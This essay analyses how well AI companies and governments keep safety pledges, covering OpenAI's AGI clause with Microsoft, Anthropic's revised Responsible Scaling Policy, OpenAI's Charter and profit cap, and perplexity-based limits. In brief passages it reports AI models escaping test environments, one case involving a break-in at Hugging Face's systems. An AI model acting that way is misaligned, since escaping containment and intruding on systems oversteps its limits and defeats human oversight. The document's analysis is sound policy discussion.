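If a pledger will let somebody else settle what its pledge leaves open, that suggests the pledge is vague because of honest uncertainty and not to leave a way out. For example, a company could promise a fifth of its profits and let an independent body choose the recipients, which would keep the pledge flexible without letting the company escape it. Pledges should also become more specific as the facts become clearer. A company that doesn't know in 2023 how to consult the world may be honest, but if it still has no plan when it is close to winning the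 AI race, the lack of a plan has come to benefit the company.

Neither test is conclusive. An outside judge may know too little about the technology or have interests of its own, so even a sincere company might want to keep the decision for itself. Game-show contestants who spoke vaguely were less likely to split the prize, but a company's vague wording may just come from its lawyers. Escape clauses, which release the pledger under stated conditions, are no easier to judge. OpenAI's clause on stepping aside and Anthropic's escape clause both depend on what rivals do, which is a reasonable condition, but it is easy to dispute whether it has been met.

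### The AGI clause

For almost seven years, part of OpenAI's contract with its largest partner, Microsoft, depended on whether OpenAI had built AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the clause through the company's public statements.

OpenAI needed money for computing power, so it offered Microsoft the right to sell its technology. But its July 2019 announcement covered only "some of our pre-AGI technologies". If OpenAI achieved AGI, Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology. This escape clause would end OpenAI's duty to its main partner just as the technology became most valuable. It also had a public purpose, because OpenAI would have found it harder to use AGI for everyone's benefit if it had already sold AGI to Microsoft.

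The trigger was unclear because OpenAI's charter defines AGI as systems that outperform humans at "most economically valuable work" without explaining how to measure "most". An AI system that could do 60% of all tasks, accounting for 40% of all wages, would meet the definition by number of tasks but not by wages. OpenAI later said that its own board would decide when it had reached AGI, which left the decision to the party that stood to gain from it.

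In December 2024, The Information reported that, under an undisclosed agreement from 2023, OpenAI would have achieved AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion in total. This gave the trigger a numerical threshold, but one based on profit rather than capability. A popular chatbot might earn that much without outperforming people at most work, while a highly capable system might never earn anything if OpenAI used it only for its own research. The test suited Microsoft, which would keep its rights until OpenAI could pay investors in full. Someone would also still have had to judge, before a system had generated such profits, whether it was able to.

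The two companies filled that gap in October 2025 by agreeing that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. Microsoft's exclusive rights would last until AGI, and its rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first. The panel would act only after OpenAI made a declaration, and the announcement did not specify who would choose the panel's members. In February 2026 the companies said that the definition and the process had not changed.

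Two months later, in April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft dropped the idea. Under the new terms, OpenAI pays Microsoft the same percentage of its revenue as before through 2030, up to a total cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Microsoft keeps a licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive. Willison and The Verge both concluded that the AGI clause no longer applied.

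| Terms | Gap filled or removed | Gap that remained |
|---|---|---|
| 2019: licence for "pre-AGI" technology | None; the companies named a trigger without a usable test | Trigger, judge |
| 2023, as reported: ability to generate about $100 billion in profits | Trigger, though with a measure of profit instead of ability | Judge |
| October 2025: expert panel, with 2030 as the limit for research rights | Judge, and part of the deadline | Who picks the panel, and whether OpenAI makes a declaration |
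| April 2026: fixed dates and a cap on payments | Removed the AGI trigger, so the payments need no judge of AGI | The public's share of the benefits |

The new terms are better for both companies because an accountant can check them. Microsoft could insist on clearer terms because OpenAI still needed its cooperation. The two companies also settled the matter before anyone had to decide whether AGI had arrived, when far more money would have been at stake.

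The public was in a much weaker position. To the extent that the clause kept AGI out of one company's hands, it was for humanity's benefit, but only OpenAI and Microsoft could amend it. They removed it by mutual consent, so neither reneged. Anyone who relies on a term in someone else's contract can lose its protection in the same way, even if both parties are honest.

### Scoring the White House commitments

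Unlike the AGI clause, which was part of a contract, the eight commitments that fifteen AI companies made to the White House in 2023 were voluntary. Apple joined them in 2024. The companies promised, among other things, to test their models for dangers, share information about risks and protect their model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) tried to assess how well all sixteen companies had kept their commitments.

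To make the eight commitments checkable, they split them into 30 indicators, each taken word for word from the text, and wrote criteria for passing each one. For instance, to get the point for empowering its trust and safety team, a company had to identify such a team and show that the team had adequate resources or real authority. Two researchers scored every company on every indicator, giving a 1 if the company had published enough evidence by the end of 2024 and a 0 if it hadn't. They initially agreed on about 76% of the 480 scores and settled the rest by discussing them with their co-authors. Much of the disagreement came from ambiguous wording in the commitments.

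The average score was 52%. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft shared the top score of 83%, and Apple came last with 13%. The companies did worst at securing model weights, where the average was 17% and eleven scored zero.

These scores measure published evidence, so a zero doesn't prove that a company broke its commitments. Only one of the eight commitments was about public reporting, and a company may have good reasons not to disclose how it secures its models. If companies published proof of only half of what they did, a score of 17% would mean a true figure of about 34%. Some companies may also have had little to protect, because they mostly didn't develop models.

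A high score can mislead too. Wang and colleagues gave credit for helpful steps even if a company also worked against the commitment. Meta got the point for protecting children because it partners with child-protection groups, although the encryption on its platform prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. The average for marking AI-generated content was 92%, but many companies passed automatically because they made no audio or images, and the seven that did averaged 84%. The scores also don't measure whether the commitments changed anything, since companies might have done the same without them.

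The study is more useful as evidence about the text of the commitments. Nobody had set up a way to monitor compliance, and the commitments were often too broad, as in the promise to advance privacy. The White House also changed their scope within months. The July 2023 commitments applied only to models more powerful than any that had already been released, so a company behind the leaders would have had almost nothing to do. From September, they applied to models more powerful than the company's own best model. This correction was sensible, but a different change could have weakened the promises just as quickly.

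Wang and colleagues recommend that future commitments specify a goal, state what evidence would show success and require companies to report on their progress. These changes would make broken promises much easier to notice, but they would not add a penalty for breaking them, and a winner might not care whether anyone noticed.

### What governments have promised

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six large technology companies signed an accord on "super intelligence". *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The accord requires four layers of control and leaves room for later federal legislation, according to *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026). *Which Tech Leaders Signed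 The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord* (Kanchwala, 2026) points out that it creates no legally binding rules.

The accord is more specific than the 2023 commitments about who judges compliance, because it provides for independent audits. But company boards are part of the oversight, and the only sanction seems to be moral. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord also offers little to other countries. Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety at about the same time, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

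The United States made a clearer promise about its own conduct in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review, where it committed to keeping a human "in the loop" for all actions critical to a president's decisions about using nuclear weapons. It is fairly clear when the promise applies, although officials could disagree about which actions are critical. The duty is weaker than it sounds, because an officer with ten seconds to approve an AI system's assessment would still count as being in the loop. No outsider can inspect the process, and each new administration can write its own review.

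A broader American pledge to spare rivals would be even harder to word. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could vow to use powerful AI only in ways that do not undermine other countries' sovereignty. But their own idea of restraint rules out only threats to a country's survival, so a winner could satisfy it and still use its AI to dictate a rival's trade policy. The pledge would also have to cover companies, because a promise that bound only the government might not reassure China. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers regarded Google DeepMind's abilities as an extension of American state power.

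China's best-known statement on sharing AI, the Global AI Governance Initiative of October 2023, says that all countries, whatever their size, strength or social system, should have equal rights to develop and use AI. This makes the beneficiaries clear, but China did not say what it would do if it won the race and another country lacked the chips to exercise this right, or who could complain. Because the duty falls on every country, China could blame others for any failure.

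China's 2024 plan to help developing countries with AI was more exact. It promised ten training programmes and seminars by the end of 2025, so anyone can check whether China kept the promise. Governments find it easy to be precise about promises like this because keeping them requires little sacrifice, so a record of keeping them is weak evidence that a government would keep a promise to share power.

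At the Seoul summit in May 2024, sixteen AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Britain and South Korea had arranged. Each company promised to define the level at which a model's risks would be intolerable. Each also made an unusually strong promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the risks below that level. The companies had to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, in France in February 2025.

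But under the Seoul commitments, each company sets its own threshold, with advice from governments "as appropriate", and decides whether its model has crossed it. A company about to win could find that its model is just below the threshold, or conclude that it had set the threshold too low, so the commitments' strict duty may never apply.

### The proposal to limit superintelligence

In late November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a trigger that companies could share. They would adopt common limits on a model's perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training, and promise not to go past each limit until they were good enough at understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower scores are better. It is *e* raised to the power of the model's loss, which is the average of −ln *p* over a text, where *p*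 is the probability the model gives to the word or fragment that actually comes next. For example, a model that always gives the right fragment a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8.

On 30 November, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people". OpenAI wants developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they pass each limit. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than surrender humanity's control over its future, and that every leading AI company should be willing to make the same commitment. *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that ignored the rules.

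The proposal therefore has a suggested measure but no number to trigger the limits and no judge. It is also unclear who can amend the limits, which matters a great deal because they are supposed to move. Altman explained that they could rise as confidence in safety measures increases and as human abilities grow, according to *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (Landymore, 2026). That is sensible if an independent body has to be confident, but if the leading company's own confidence is enough, the company can raise the limit whenever it reaches that limit. Stephen Downes, commenting on OpenAI's post, called it a fancy way of saying "there are no limits".

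That may be too harsh for a first proposal. OpenAI published its own perplexity scores, which help competitors. It also reports that it temporarily stopped training and testing its strongest models in September, when an AI agent broke out of a restricted test environment. But that pause was voluntary and doesn't oblige the company to pause again.

Outsiders could check a model's perplexity if everyone used the same test, but perplexity leaves out much of what makes a model capable. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz noted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (thezvi, 2026) that OpenAI's scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. Nearly all of the company's progress in that period came from later stages of training, so a limit set just beyond GPT-4's score would have stopped very little of it.

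Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimates how much progress a cap on perplexity would allow. Among open-weight reasoning models, those with the same perplexity improved about 52% as fast as the best available models (95% confidence interval 35% to 75%). If that holds elsewhere, a cap could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov isn't sure it does, particularly if a cap led companies to put all their effort into other methods.

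Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to OpenAI on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed Pachocki's openness and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but listed three drawbacks of using loss as a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives the details.

The first is that loss does not reflect improvements from reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models practise tasks and receive feedback. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general ability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but is less capable, scoring 137 against 149, so a limit based on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 before o3.

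Kaplan also argues that a developer could game the measure at almost no cost, by changing its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays just as capable. Finally, a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely to produce AI systems that depart from human intentions.

The AGI clause had a similar problem. Outsiders can check profits or perplexity more easily than whether a system is AGI or too clever to control, but profits and perplexity measure something different. Precise triggers can also go out of date. California's 2025 law on advanced AI applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, but 凤凰网 reports that most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 were trained with fewer, including some that advanced the state of the art.

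Kaplan suggests also tracking how capable models are once fully trained, how well they can evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. A company would find it harder to game all of these than just one. But the measures will sometimes give conflicting results, as they do for GPT-4.5 and o3, and unless the companies agree on who decides which one counts, each will decide for itself.

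## Two case records: OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI and Anthropic have both rewritten promises that were specific enough to compare with their replacements. OpenAI had promised to step aside for a safer project and to limit its investors' returns. Anthropic had promised to pause if it could not make its models safe. Both companies made these changes while still racing, when investors, rivals and regulators could all hurt them. Their records are therefore evidence of how promises hold up under competition, but only indirect evidence of what either company would do after winning.

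### Stepping aside for a safer project

OpenAI was still purely a nonprofit laboratory when it published its Charter in April 2018. OpenAI worried that late AGI development would become "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". It therefore promised that if a value-aligned, safety-conscious project came close to building AGI first, it would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". It would work out the details case by case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

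This promise would fall due when OpenAI was losing the race, so the main worry is that stepping aside becomes more expensive as the company grows, not that OpenAI would be too powerful to punish. In 2018 OpenAI had little to give up by joining another laboratory's project. By late 2025 it was worth around $500 billion, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), and stepping aside would probably have destroyed much of that value.

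OpenAI also decides for itself whether a rival is close enough to AGI, and safety-conscious enough, for the promise to apply. Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) that Anthropic was arguably in the lead by then, but OpenAI could reply that Anthropic failed one of these conditions, and no outsider could prove it wrong. The promise also applies only if the other project gets close "before we do". Suppose OpenAI gives a rival a 60% chance of building AGI within two years and itself a 65% chance. It could then keep competing, even though it had said it feared such a close race.

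Altman's principles of April 2026 contain no promise to step aside. In the closest passage, Altman expected periods when OpenAI would have to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further. That could lead to a joint pause, but it doesn't oblige OpenAI to stop competing. Altman noted that OpenAI had become "a much larger force in the world" and promised to be open about when, how and why its operating principles change, but he did not explain why the promise to step aside was missing. Desmarais (2026), in *OpenAI just changed its principles. Here's what's changing*, took the omission to mean that OpenAI would no longer step aside, and pointed to its rivalry with Anthropic.

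### Whether the Charter still stands

Altman could not have repealed the Charter alone, because OpenAI had made an agreement about it six months earlier. In 2025 the company wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. The attorneys general of California and Delaware, who supervise charities, could have sued to stop it. In return for not objecting, Delaware required the new company to use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). Under the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025), the company must publish the Charter as the principles it will use. That agreement ends only if both sides consent in writing, and a San Francisco court settles disputes over it.

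The Charter, including the promise to step aside, still seems to stand formally, but it would be hard to enforce. *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed the restructuring, welcomed the requirement as a renewed commitment. It added that the promise would legally bind the company only if it were in the certificate of incorporation, which it isn't. OpenAI must give California 21 days' notice before agreeing to change the company's mission, but the list of changes that require notice does not include the Charter. In September 2026, the coalition asked OpenAI to confirm that it still holds to the promise and to describe how it has prepared to carry it out (Not For Private Gain, 2026).

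OpenAI hasn't clearly broken this promise, since no rival has indisputably met its conditions. It is best described as an incomplete pledge that OpenAI would now have to give up much more to keep. Leaving such a pledge out of a new statement also attracts less criticism than revoking it, because OpenAI doesn't have to announce a decision that people could oppose.

### The cap on investors' returns

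In 2019 OpenAI set up a company that could take investors' money but capped their returns. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and any returns beyond that would be "owned by the original OpenAI Nonprofit entity". This was a promise about what would happen if OpenAI won, because returns could exceed the cap only if the company became extraordinarily successful. In 2023 Altman still described the cap to the US Senate as one of the company's safeguards.

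A year later, investors wanted the cap removed. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that OpenAI raised $6.6 billion in late 2024 on the condition that the money would turn into debt unless the company restructured and let investors hold shares without a cap. In May 2025, Altman told employees that the cap had made sense when it looked as if one AGI project might dominate, but not in a world with many. In a letter to California's attorney general that month, OpenAI (2025) defended the wider restructuring plan, saying the nonprofit would stay in control and become a significant shareholder.

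Altman's reason is weaker than it sounds. If many companies share the market, few investors will earn 100 times their money, so keeping the cap would cost them little. The cap matters mainly if one company dominates, which is the situation it was designed for. However, OpenAI had expected to set lower caps for later investors and hasn't disclosed them, so some of those caps might have limited returns even if OpenAI succeeded without dominating.

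OpenAI completed the restructuring in October 2025. The nonprofit lost its right to everything above the caps and received 26% of the shares, then worth about $130 billion. It also received a warrant for more shares if the company's value rises at least tenfold within 15 years. The following example assumes that investors put in 1, and compares a simple cap of 100 on their returns with a 26% stake for the nonprofit. It leaves out the warrant and the small stake that the nonprofit reportedly held before.

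| Total returns | Nonprofit's share with the cap | Nonprofit's share with 26% |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0 | 13 |
| 135 | 35 | 35 |
| 10,000 | 9,900 | 2,600 |

The nonprofit therefore does better than before if OpenAI is moderately successful and much worse if it wins an enormous windfall. California made its consent conditional on the deal being financially fair to the nonprofit, and Delaware hired its own financial adviser to check. But a deal can be fair on average and still give the public less in the one outcome the cap was meant for. The coalition Not For Private Gain called the deal a loss for the public unless the shares and the warrant together come close to what the nonprofit gave up. Nobody outside can calculate whether they do, because OpenAI hasn't published the warrant's terms. In its earlier *An Open Letter*, the coalition objected that safeguards Altman had called important to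 the mission in 2023 had become obstacles to it in 2024.

Calculation under pressure is the explanation for reneging that best fits the cap. OpenAI gave up the promise in exchange for money it needed to stay in the race. When O'Keefe and colleagues proposed the Windfall Clause, they foresaw that investors might prefer companies that had not promised away their windfall. The investors could refuse to invest, as stronger parties do in models of renegotiation, but the people who would have benefited from the cap had no part in the negotiations.

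The attorneys general partly made up for that. In January 2025 newspapers reported that the nonprofit might receive about $30 billion in shares, or between 9% and 19% of the company. After nine more months of public pressure and official review, it received 26%. Part of the rise in the stake's dollar value came from OpenAI's growth in value, but the larger percentage suggests that having someone who can block a revision helps.

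### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, set out the safety measures the company would need before its models gained certain dangerous abilities, such as helping people make biological weapons. Anthropic committed to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" whenever it could not keep up with those measures. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar policies. California, New York and the European Union have also drawn on these policies in their laws.

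Anthropic widened the exceptions to its promise in the second version and dropped the general promise in the third.

| Version | When Anthropic would or would not have to hold back |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | It might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe that AI could help to prevent |
| October 2024 | It might lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent ones |
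| February 2026 | It has no general duty to pause, but promises delays if it is clearly ahead or if all its close competitors have strong safety measures |

The 2023 exception was for something like a war, while the 2024 escape clause covered ordinary competition with a less careful company. To use the 2024 clause, Anthropic would have had to admit how dangerous AI, including its own, had become and press the American government to act.

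In the third version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic moved its most demanding measures into a list of recommendations for the whole industry and wrote that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen. It promised to keep its existing protections, publish regular reports on its models' risks, and set public safety goals that are not hard commitments.

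One of the remaining promises applies if Anthropic is winning. If Anthropic has or will soon have a "highly capable" model, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. For now, "highly capable" means able to compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 pace into one. A company that is far ahead loses little by waiting, so Anthropic has more reason to keep this promise than the old one. But the duty lasts only "until and unless we no longer believe we have a significant lead". If Anthropic were a year ahead, it could keep the promise in full if making its model safe took six months, but if it took two years, the lead would run out first and Anthropic could resume development with the safety work unfinished.

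Anthropic also decides whether it has a lead, and its chief executive and board can change the policy after consulting a trust that appoints some of the directors. A promise to hold back while ahead is of little use to others if the leader can remove it after taking the lead.

### The reasons and the objections

Jared Kaplan told Time magazine that Anthropic would not have helped anyone by stopping training models, and that unilateral commitments made little sense while competitors were racing ahead. Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version of the policy, gave a longer defence. He thought the old policy had worked when it set a demanding goal that staff could reach, such as making it hard to trick models into helping with weapons. But later stages seemed to require protecting models from theft by the best-resourced governments, and he saw no way to do that in time without pausing,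 possibly for years. He also thought that pausing alone would make Anthropic look alarmist and encourage its rivals.

Karnofsky doesn't rule out that Anthropic should one day pause alone, but he objects to promising it because he doubts that anyone can specify the right circumstances in advance. This is a respectable argument for flexibility, but it would justify withdrawing almost any promise about a technology this uncertain.

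Williams and Freund criticised the change at first but became more favourable. They think Anthropic is now more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. A pause would have been a convincing sign of danger and might have moved governments to act, whereas a published report admitting high risk will get less attention. They also fear that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises. But they had already thought a pause unlikely, and they prefer honesty about constraints to a promise that the company would not keep. If Anthropic had kept the promise and relied on its escape clause, it would have had a reason to play down the risks it was adding. They also value the new risk reports because these include some models that Anthropic uses only internally.

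The angriest complaint is about what Anthropic's staff had told people. Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, says employees told him on more than a dozen occasions that the policy bound them to the mast, like Ulysses. In 2023 the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger scolded a critic for doubting the policy, saying that the conditions for pausing "are very clear". After the revision, Hubinger said he had meant only that the policy made clear where the lines were, not that the lines would never move. Mowshowitz finds this unconvincing. He thinks people relied on the promise and that Anthropic should answer for breaking it, even if breaking it was right. He still thinks announcing the change early is better than silently breaking the promise later.

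Almost all mainstream coverage of the change described Anthropic as abandoning or walking back its core safety promises, according to Mowshowitz, who gives The Wall Street Journal's "Anthropic Dials Back AI Safety Commitments" as the central example. He thinks this account leaves a lot out but isn't wrong. Some people who follow the company closely went further and concluded that no AI company's safety commitments are worth anything. These reactions are evidence that the change damaged Anthropic's reputation, but they don't settle whether Anthropic had made a binding promise.

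### Which explanation fits Anthropic

The timing is consistent with calculated reneging. Anthropic's leaders thought there was a reasonable chance that their models would reach the most demanding thresholds within two years, so the company dropped the promise shortly before it was likely to become very expensive. Its leaders and many of its staff also own shares that would lose value in a long pause. But in the models of why winners renege, the penalties for reneging have become too weak to matter, whereas Anthropic could expect bad headlines and angry supporters, and got both. It looks more like a company that expected to be unable to afford its promise than a winner whom nobody can punish.

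Anthropic also says it learned from experience, and in part it clearly did. Nobody had run such a policy before, and the company found that strict thresholds gave it a reason not to admit that a model had crossed one. The central lesson, that rivals might not hold back, is harder to call a discovery. Anthropic had allowed for that possibility in its 2024 escape clause, and critics had predicted from the start that competition would weaken the promise. Sam Bowman, an Anthropic researcher, admitted that "we misjudged what the environment would look like at this point".

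A company that has honestly changed its mind should apply the new view even where that is inconvenient. Anthropic did so to some extent, since its risk reports could embarrass it. But Williams and Freund list other unconditional promises it could have made without giving up much, such as a minimum number of staff for its safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain level of ability. They also argue that a company that blames a lack of coordination should campaign harder for regulation than Anthropic has.

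Competition probably explains more than greed or learning alone. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a firm may want to stop if its rival stops and to continue otherwise, and Anthropic now describes itself in much the same way. Its promise to hold back when clearly ahead is what one would expect if competition was the real obstacle. Competition explains why the original promise became hard to keep, but not why Anthropic didn't say more plainly when making it that it depended on others.

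Defenders can answer that the promise was always conditional. Karnofsky had helped develop the idea of such policies in 2023 and had written about escape clauses for them. The wording supports this defence quite well from October 2024 onwards but poorly before that, because the earlier exception was for an extreme emergency, and competition with a slightly less careful company is not one. The 2026 version also went further than the 2024 clause. That clause released Anthropic when someone else moved first, whereas Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic may now be the first to cross a threshold.

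The most likely account combines these explanations. Anthropic sincerely underestimated what its promise would require, and competition then made the promise harder to keep. The company could remove the promise before it had to act on it, because no outsider had to agree to the change. If so, a sincere company with a good reason to keep its word kept it for less than three years, while under far more scrutiny than a winner would face.

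### Promises kept at a cost

Both companies have also kept inconvenient promises. An inconvenient act counts as keeping a promise only if an earlier pledge required it.

By this standard, Anthropic kept part of its policy in May 2025. It could no longer adequately show that its newest model was below the threshold for helping people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons, so it switched on the stronger protections that the policy required. Karnofsky says this took work across many departments, and customers complained about filters that blocked harmless requests. He doubts that Anthropic would have achieved the same resistance to misuse without something like the policy. But Anthropic could add the protections without pausing development, so the episode is little evidence of whether it would have paused if the policy had required it.

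In February 2026 Anthropic refused to give the Trump administration unrestricted military use of its AI. Desmarais reports that the government then labelled the company a supply chain risk and told federal agencies to stop using its AI assistant, Claude. Anthropic gave up a valuable customer on principle, but its scaling policy did not require the refusal, so this is not evidence that it kept a promise.

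OpenAI's best example is its slowdown in August 2026. The company had promised in its Preparedness Framework, a safety policy dating from 2023, to hold back a model with "critical" abilities until it had suitable safeguards. For hacking, critical means roughly that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out such abilities in its upcoming model, Astra. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the framework required the company to slow Astra's development until the safeguards were ready.

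OpenAI halted some of its most advanced training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run for longer. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) mentions "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimates that monitoring requires extra computing equal to roughly 20% of the model use being monitored. In August, OpenAI's safety lead, Mia Glaese, said it was "very far from everything running back to normal" (Harrison Dupré, *OpenAI Halts AI Training on Advanced Model*, 2026).

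Not all of this counts as keeping a promise. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) links the two-week halt to an earlier incident, when other OpenAI models escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. The framework did require the slowdown on Astra itself, but OpenAI decided when that slowdown could end. OpenAI restarted the large run on 28 August. Four days later, it confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level and declared its safeguards good enough for release.

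OpenAI had also left the promise unfinished. According to Not For Private Gain, the framework listed no safeguards for critical models because OpenAI had intended to add them before any model reached that level. The company therefore had to work them out under pressure, and *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (Axios, 2026) reports that it was rewriting the framework just as its models reached the thresholds. In May 2026, OpenAI had published a second, narrower framework to comply with California and European law. Violating that framework can lead to penalties in California, but it omits the duty to stop development at the critical level. OpenAI kept its stricter promise in August, but the state could not have enforced it.

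People with some independence from management have delayed OpenAI's models too. Zico Kolter, who chairs the nonprofit's safety committee, testified in a 2026 trial that the committee had formally asked for delays twice and met no resistance. The agreements with the attorneys general guarantee the committee's power to halt releases. Kolter's testimony is encouraging, although the public doesn't know which models the committee delayed, for how long or why.

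The same agreements gave OpenAI a year to have a second director who sat only on the nonprofit's board. It appointed the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano on 9 September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review by campaigners, calls this the bare minimum. The appointment was also a far smaller sacrifice than stepping aside for a rival or pausing for years. But OpenAI could not easily reinterpret this promise or drop it unilaterally, because the duty and the deadline were clear and California could have taken the company to court.
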